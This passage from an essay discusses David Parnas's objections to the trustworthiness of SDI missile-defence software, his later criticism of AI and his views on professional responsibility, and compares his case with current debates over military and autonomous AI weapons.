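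Parnas admired some AI-1 work, but he thought its successes came from ordinary scientific study of one problem at a time, and he found no general technique in it that would help SDI. He considered AI-2 dangerous because the rules that experts give are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, so programmers add a new rule whenever they meet a case the old ones do not cover. Eventually nobody understands the program well enough to predict when it will fail. Supporters of AI-2 always cited the same practical success, a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, but Parnas had read that this program had become a "maintenance nightmare".

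SDI's hardest problem was telling warheads from decoys, and Parnas asked whether any human being could do this reliably by looking at objects in ballistic flight. If nobody could, even a good method of copying experts would not have solved the problem, because programmers would have had no expertise to copy.

Modern AI has removed this obstacle. Neural networks learn from examples, so they can become better than any human at a task without anyone explaining the rules to them. But the examples have to resemble what the system will face in use. A chess program can learn by playing against itself because simulated games follow the same rules as real ones. A system that writes proofs can learn from a checker that marks every attempt correctly. Engineers could train a missile-defence system on their own test flights and on simulated decoys, but they would have no recordings of a decoy that the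 enemy had kept secret until the attack.

### Parnas's later case against AI

Parnas widened his criticism in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a column for *Communications of the ACM*. Many of his examples came from the 1960s, when he was a student and then a young professor. Around 1964 Robert Dupchak, a fellow student, built a small box that played penny matching, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The box recorded its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat. It beat the students consistently, and they decided it must be very intelligent. Anyone who knew how it worked could beat it, so Parnas thought it would be dangerous to rely on such a program for anything serious.

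In 1967 Parnas was an examiner for a doctoral thesis about a program that supposedly understood drawings and English. A user could draw shapes on a screen and ask whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. The program worked well when its author demonstrated it, but when Parnas tried it himself, he repeatedly found examples that made it fail. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". Missile defence software would have to work against an attacker who was trying to make it fail.

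Parnas did not reject heuristics altogether. He thought a program could use them safely under either of two conditions:

- The specification allows several acceptable answers, and the heuristic only chooses among them or decides the order in which to present them.
- The heuristic speeds up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists.

In a Montreal talk, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) said more simply that programmers should use heuristics only when a correct result does not depend on a correct heuristic choice. AI-written proofs satisfy this rule because a proof checker rejects the model's wrong guesses, which then only waste time. A neural network that picks out warheads does not satisfy it, because nothing would check its answer before the interceptors had to launch.

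He also warned that programs that "almost always work" can be dangerous, because people learn to depend on them. When such a program fails, its users may not notice, or may no longer know how to manage without it.

In a published letter titled *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a reader, Uri Kartoun, took Parnas to be worried that AI could make people superfluous. He proposed a formula for the risk, like the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Parnas replied that others had expressed that fear but he did not share it. He was concerned that programs designed by AI methods, without solid mathematical models behind them, would be untrustworthy. He added that no formula could reliably predict the risk of something nobody had properly defined.

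Some of the column is now wrong. Parnas wrote that character recognition was an unsolved problem and that the best solution was to avoid it. AI systems now read printed and handwritten text in most ordinary conditions. He also wrote that neural networks could perform simple tasks, that conventional programs were generally more efficient, and that there was no reason to think brain-like models were a practical way to solve problems. This view was already doubtful in 2017, when neural networks were the leading method for image recognition and translation. They have since been trained to write software and prove theorems. Parnas was right that a neural network can compute nothing that an ordinary computer cannot, but he could not predict from this theoretical point what people would manage to build.

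His claim about trust does not depend on these mistakes, because a very capable program can still fail without warning. But he overstated this claim too. He wrote that "we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works", whereas in 1985 he had explained that people trust large programs mainly because they have used and corrected them. By that standard, people can reasonably trust a neural network that has translated millions of documents, even if nobody can explain how it chooses each word. Meyer similarly argues that a program that reads medical images with fewer mistakes than the best doctors is worth using.

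The claim is much stronger where there is no record of use. Engineers who understand a conventional program can at least reason about what it will do in an untested situation. They can do this far less well with a neural network, so using one to identify warheads would make realistic tests even more important.

Parnas himself compared AI with missile defence in a 2018 interview with Peter Denning for *Communications of the ACM*. He said that both fields were full of exaggerated claims and poorly defined terms, and that both would "produce systems that cannot be trusted". He ended the Montreal talk by advising his audience to fear "sloppiness, not power". The talk and the interview are his latest known statements on AI, and both came before the language models that now write programs and proofs.

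## Professional duty and the precedent for AI weapons

In his 1987 interview, Parnas said that many engineers accepted everything he had written about the software and still took the SDIO's money. Scientists who knew that the defence Reagan had described was not real repeatedly told him that SDI was good for their laboratory or company. Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate.

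Parnas came to condemn this attitude gradually. In his resignation letter, he wrote that scientists had a duty to tell the public they could not do what the President had asked. In the eighth essay, he wrote that Americans were willing to spend huge sums on SDI because of the hope it offered. He asked whether it was honest to keep that hope alive for the sake of the research, and whether it was wise to let policymakers assume that the system might be possible. He declined to answer either question, saying he was "not an expert on moral or political issues".

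By 1988 Parnas had written an essay titled *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*. Stanford University's *Obligations*, a course project on computing ethics, lists three rules he drew from the affair: professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore moral or ethical standards, and must make sure they are solving a real problem and not just pleasing their superiors.

The rule about real problems matters most here. The SDIO had asked its panel to recommend research, and a list of interesting topics would have satisfied it. But the President had asked for a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. If nothing on the list could lead to one, an expert who submitted it without saying so would have pleased the client and left the problem unsolved. Researchers may still work on things that could fail, but on Parnas's view they may not let a sponsor go on paying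 for a result they do not expect.

### The Pentagon as a buyer of research

Parnas also thought SDI was a poor way to fund research, apart from any moral objections. In nearly 20 years of working with Defense Department funding, he had seen expensive projects produce enormous reports that nobody used, and separate teams do almost identical work. Some of the waste came from a misunderstanding in which contractors took approaches they considered unwise because their customers asked for them, while the customers defended ideas they did not understand because they thought the contractors believed in them.

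Parnas blamed the way the Pentagon chose its projects. He argued that judging applied research takes both successful researchers and engineers who have built real systems. The Pentagon employed such people, but most of the researchers worked in its laboratories, and managers often thought the engineers too valuable to spend their time reading proposals. That left the decisions to officials he called "technocrats". He considered most of them honest and hard-working, but said that very often they had been unsuccessful at research or at building systems, or had gone into administration straight from university. They could not judge the proposals themselves, so they asked people they knew, who might be neither expert nor impartial.

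Parnas thought the SDIO was a typical case, too busy promoting its programme to judge the research in it. Nobody on its computing panel had built battle-management software or was an expert in calculating trajectories or recognising patterns. He wrote that all the members "stand to profit from continuation of the program".

That charge is the weakest part of the essay. The academics on the panel could hope for grants, but Parnas did not explain what the two Navy scientific officers and the retired general on it would each gain. People with an interest in the outcome can still be right, and this panel did tell the SDIO that its contractors' designs would not work. Parnas's own research on information hiding, which the Pentagon had paid for, is also an awkward exception to his complaint about military funding.

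Supporters of SDI denied that they were selling a false hope. Offutt had already answered that SDI was a research programme, and in November 1985 some scientists and other participants at a Washington seminar signed a similar statement. Thomsen (2018) reprints parts of it in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a case study for ethics classes. The signers supported research to find out whether a defence was feasible, and they thought it morally better to defend against missiles than to rely on the threat to fire them. Student writers made a cruder case in The Harvard Crimson's *A Disquieting Refusal* (1985), citing the moon landing and asking when scientists had ever backed down from a challenge.

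The seminar statement is a good reply to Parnas's accusation, because someone who sincerely thinks the question is open breaks none of his rules by studying it. The accusation holds only against people who agreed with him in private and took the money anyway.

### When the experts disagree

Parnas told the Los Angeles Times that he would stake his "professional reputation" on the failure of SDI research. Seitz was undecided that summer, but by December his panel had reached the opposite view from Parnas. A duty to speak up when you know something is impossible does little to help the public here, because each side may feel sure.

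Bowyer has his students apply the joint professional code of the two main American computing societies, which dates from the late 1990s. It requires software engineers to report promptly to their client if, in their opinion, a project is likely to fail. By that standard, Parnas needed only an honest opinion, not certainty, to write to Offutt. The code also requires engineers to approve software only if they have good grounds to believe that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. Like Parnas, it places the burden of proof on those who want to rely on the software. Neither rule would have obliged him to resign or anyone else to turn down a research grant.

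When experts genuinely disagree, they can at least disclose what they stand to gain and give reasons that others can check. Parnas published his reasons, debated members of the panel in public and later joined Seitz in advising the OTA study. That study was a better guide for Congress than either the resignation or the Eastport report, because neither side controlled the findings.

Thomsen warns that the public may lose faith in technical advice if scientists mix it with their political opinions. Parnas kept the two apart in 1985, but less so afterwards. In 1987 he and Cohen, the panel's chairman, set out their positions in *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility*. Cohen wanted SDI built for defence, while Parnas wanted it cancelled because he thought it would be destabilising. Whether a defence is destabilising depends on how the Soviet Union would react, and a software engineer has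 no special authority on that. John McCarthy's complaint that computer scientists had exaggerated the relevance of their expertise applies more to this later argument than to the eight essays.

Experts can still disagree when there is a real program to examine. Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked for the defence contractor TRW, alleged that the company knew its software for telling warheads from decoys performed far worse than it had told the government. According to Bowyer, one Pentagon criminal investigator thought the proof was irrefutable. A review team found the programs well designed, provided the Pentagon was right about the warheads and decoys an enemy would use. The experts were again divided over the unknown that Parnas had pointed to in 1985.

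### The boycott, the award and the classroom

Parnas resigned alone, but thousands of academics signed a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote and circulated nationally. Thomsen reprints the full text. The signers called a reliable defence of the population technically infeasible and said a more limited one would speed up the arms race. They also feared that SDI money would bring secrecy onto campuses. They argued that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to the programme just when the SDIO was looking for prestigious partners to impress Congress.

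According to the pledge, members of Congress may take a scientist's participation as a sign that the project is sound. This fills a gap in Parnas's case, because a scientist might otherwise say that the money will be spent anyway and that taking it misleads nobody.

Some opponents of SDI disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1960s, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues over what research to do and whose money to accept. He wrote that academics properly judge each other's work on its merits, but that they harm a university when they also judge which causes are just. The biologist Philip Siekevitz answered in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the funding was itself the result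 of politics. He argued that scientists could resist that political pressure and should be free to tell other scientists so.

Ruina's warning hardly applies to a man who resigns and publishes his reasons. It applies more to a pledge circulated in a department where junior researchers depend on senior ones. It also applies to some extent to Parnas's use of the word "violation" in the title of his essay, since he thereby accuses everyone who stayed, including those who honestly disagreed with him.

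Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which had sponsored the MIT debate, gave Parnas its Norbert Wiener Award in 1987, the first year of the prize. CPSR presented the award until 2013, and when the group closed, IEEE SSIT, an engineers' society concerned with the social effects of technology, took it over. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, announced after the Second World War that he would no longer publish work that could help militarists, but Parnas was still working for the Navy when he attacked SDI. Parnas later moved closer to the peace movement and was president of Science for Peace, a Canadian group, from 1990 to 1993.

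His essays also became teaching material. Bowyer's students reduce the technical argument to premises and a conclusion, then discuss whether Parnas was right to resign. The collection *Engineering Ethics* reprinted his essay on responsibility in 2017. Later retellings have not always been accurate. Parnas was an ordinary member of an advisory panel, and Offutt partly agreed with him, but the Stanford project describes officials who "lambasted" him after he gave up a "position of leadership".

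### Parallels in the disputes over AI weapons

People who write about autonomous weapons, or who have resigned over military AI, rarely seem to cite Parnas. The best-known cases parallel his, and many concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018.

Laura Nolan, a programmer who resigned from Google over Maven, reasons most like Parnas. In *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, she accepts the ethical, political and legal objections to autonomous weapons but adds a technological one, which starts from the fact that all software has bugs and testing has limits. Liz O'Sullivan, who quit the AI company Clarifai, resembles Parnas only in having resigned. In an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, she described leaving as a moral decision about building weapons.

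*Why AI researchers shouldn't turn their backs on the military* (Knight, 2018) reports that more than 2,400 AI researchers had just promised not to build weapons that decide on their own whom to kill, much as the campus signers had refused SDI money. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, told Knight that researchers who want change need to do more than opt out. Parnas did more, since he spent years after his resignation explaining his objections to officials and the public.

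At least two people took part in both debates. Jon Jacky, who had warned about SDI's software in 1985, later wrote the essay *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had helped found CPSR, co-wrote an open letter from more than 90 academics asking Google to end its work on Maven. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* quotes the letter.

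Despite the parallels, Parnas's motive differed from that of many Maven protesters. He resigned because he thought the system could not be trusted to work, whereas they feared what the military would do with AI that worked well.

### What Parnas thought about weapons

Parnas's own views complicate citing him against AI weapons in general, because he did not rule out all weapons work. In the 1987 interview he said that force was legitimate only against those who use or threaten it to impose their will, and that it should do as little damage as possible. He therefore approved of making weapons "more precise and accurate", so that they could be used against armed forces without harming others. Ideally, he thought, an international police force would control them. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country. He also wanted no more contracts with the American military, which he no longer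 regarded as a force for security, but he would consider work that made smaller countries such as Canada safer.

Supporters of AI weapons often promise this kind of precision. If a weapon did hit fewer civilians, and its makers had good evidence of that, Parnas's 1987 principles would count in its favour.

Many campaigners would still object. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* argues that humans must stay in the decision to fire, and asks whom we would hold responsible if a computer made that decision wrongly. Better software could resolve Parnas's objection but not this one. In his 2018 Montreal talk, Parnas said that his own concerns, which were about trustworthiness, were "very different" from those of activists who feared "killer robots" without morality.

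The two positions do overlap on responsibility. Parnas said in the same talk that machines do not need ethics, because the people who design, sell and use them must be ethical. He thought builders had to know when a device could not be trusted and tell its users. An arms company that followed this rule would have to state the conditions in which its target recognition fails, which it could do only after testing the system in those conditions.

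### How far the comparison with SDI holds

AI weapons differ so much that each kind has to be compared with SDI separately. The first case is a small drone that finds and attacks vehicles on its own. An army can test it against real vehicles on a range, with jamming and decoys, as often as it can afford. The 4,600 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be expensive but possible, whereas SDI could not have had even one. The range still has to resemble the battlefield, and the trials provide little evidence of how the drone would perform in a crowded city if nobody tested it in one.

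Programmers can also correct such a drone's software while it is in use. In the war in Ukraine, both sides change their drones' software as the enemy changes its jamming, much as programmers once flew out to Navy ships to fix software. But they can only fix a mistake that somebody has noticed. If a drone kills a farmer and the army records him as a soldier, the programmers won't learn of the mistake.

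The time available for human intervention varies more. An operator can confirm a drone's target if the radio link works, but armies want autonomous drones partly because enemies jam that link. Software that only recommends targets leaves people plenty of time to check them, but they may not use it. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that some intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, the officers' brief checks show the danger Parnas saw in programs that almost always work.

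A drone failure may kill several people, but the army can investigate and ground the other drones. A failure of SDI could have let missiles destroy whole cities. The difference in scale shrinks when thousands of weapons run the same program, because an enemy who finds a way to deceive one can deceive them all before anybody can change the software. A war between major powers might begin with such an attack, and neither side would have tested its weapons against the other's secret countermeasures.

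AI that warned of a nuclear attack or helped choose a response would match SDI on all four points. Nobody could test it in a real nuclear crisis or correct it afterwards, officials would have only minutes to question its advice, and one mistake could start a war. Parnas's argument applies to it almost unchanged, but is much weaker against a drone that an army has tested thoroughly and uses in conditions like those of the tests.

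### The rules so far

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

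The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, already contains something like Parnas's demand. Besides human judgement over the use of force, which is the campaigners' main concern, it calls for realistic tests to show that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. If nobody can test a weapon in this way, a strict reading of the directive would lead to the conclusion Parnas reached about SDI, that it could not be trusted.
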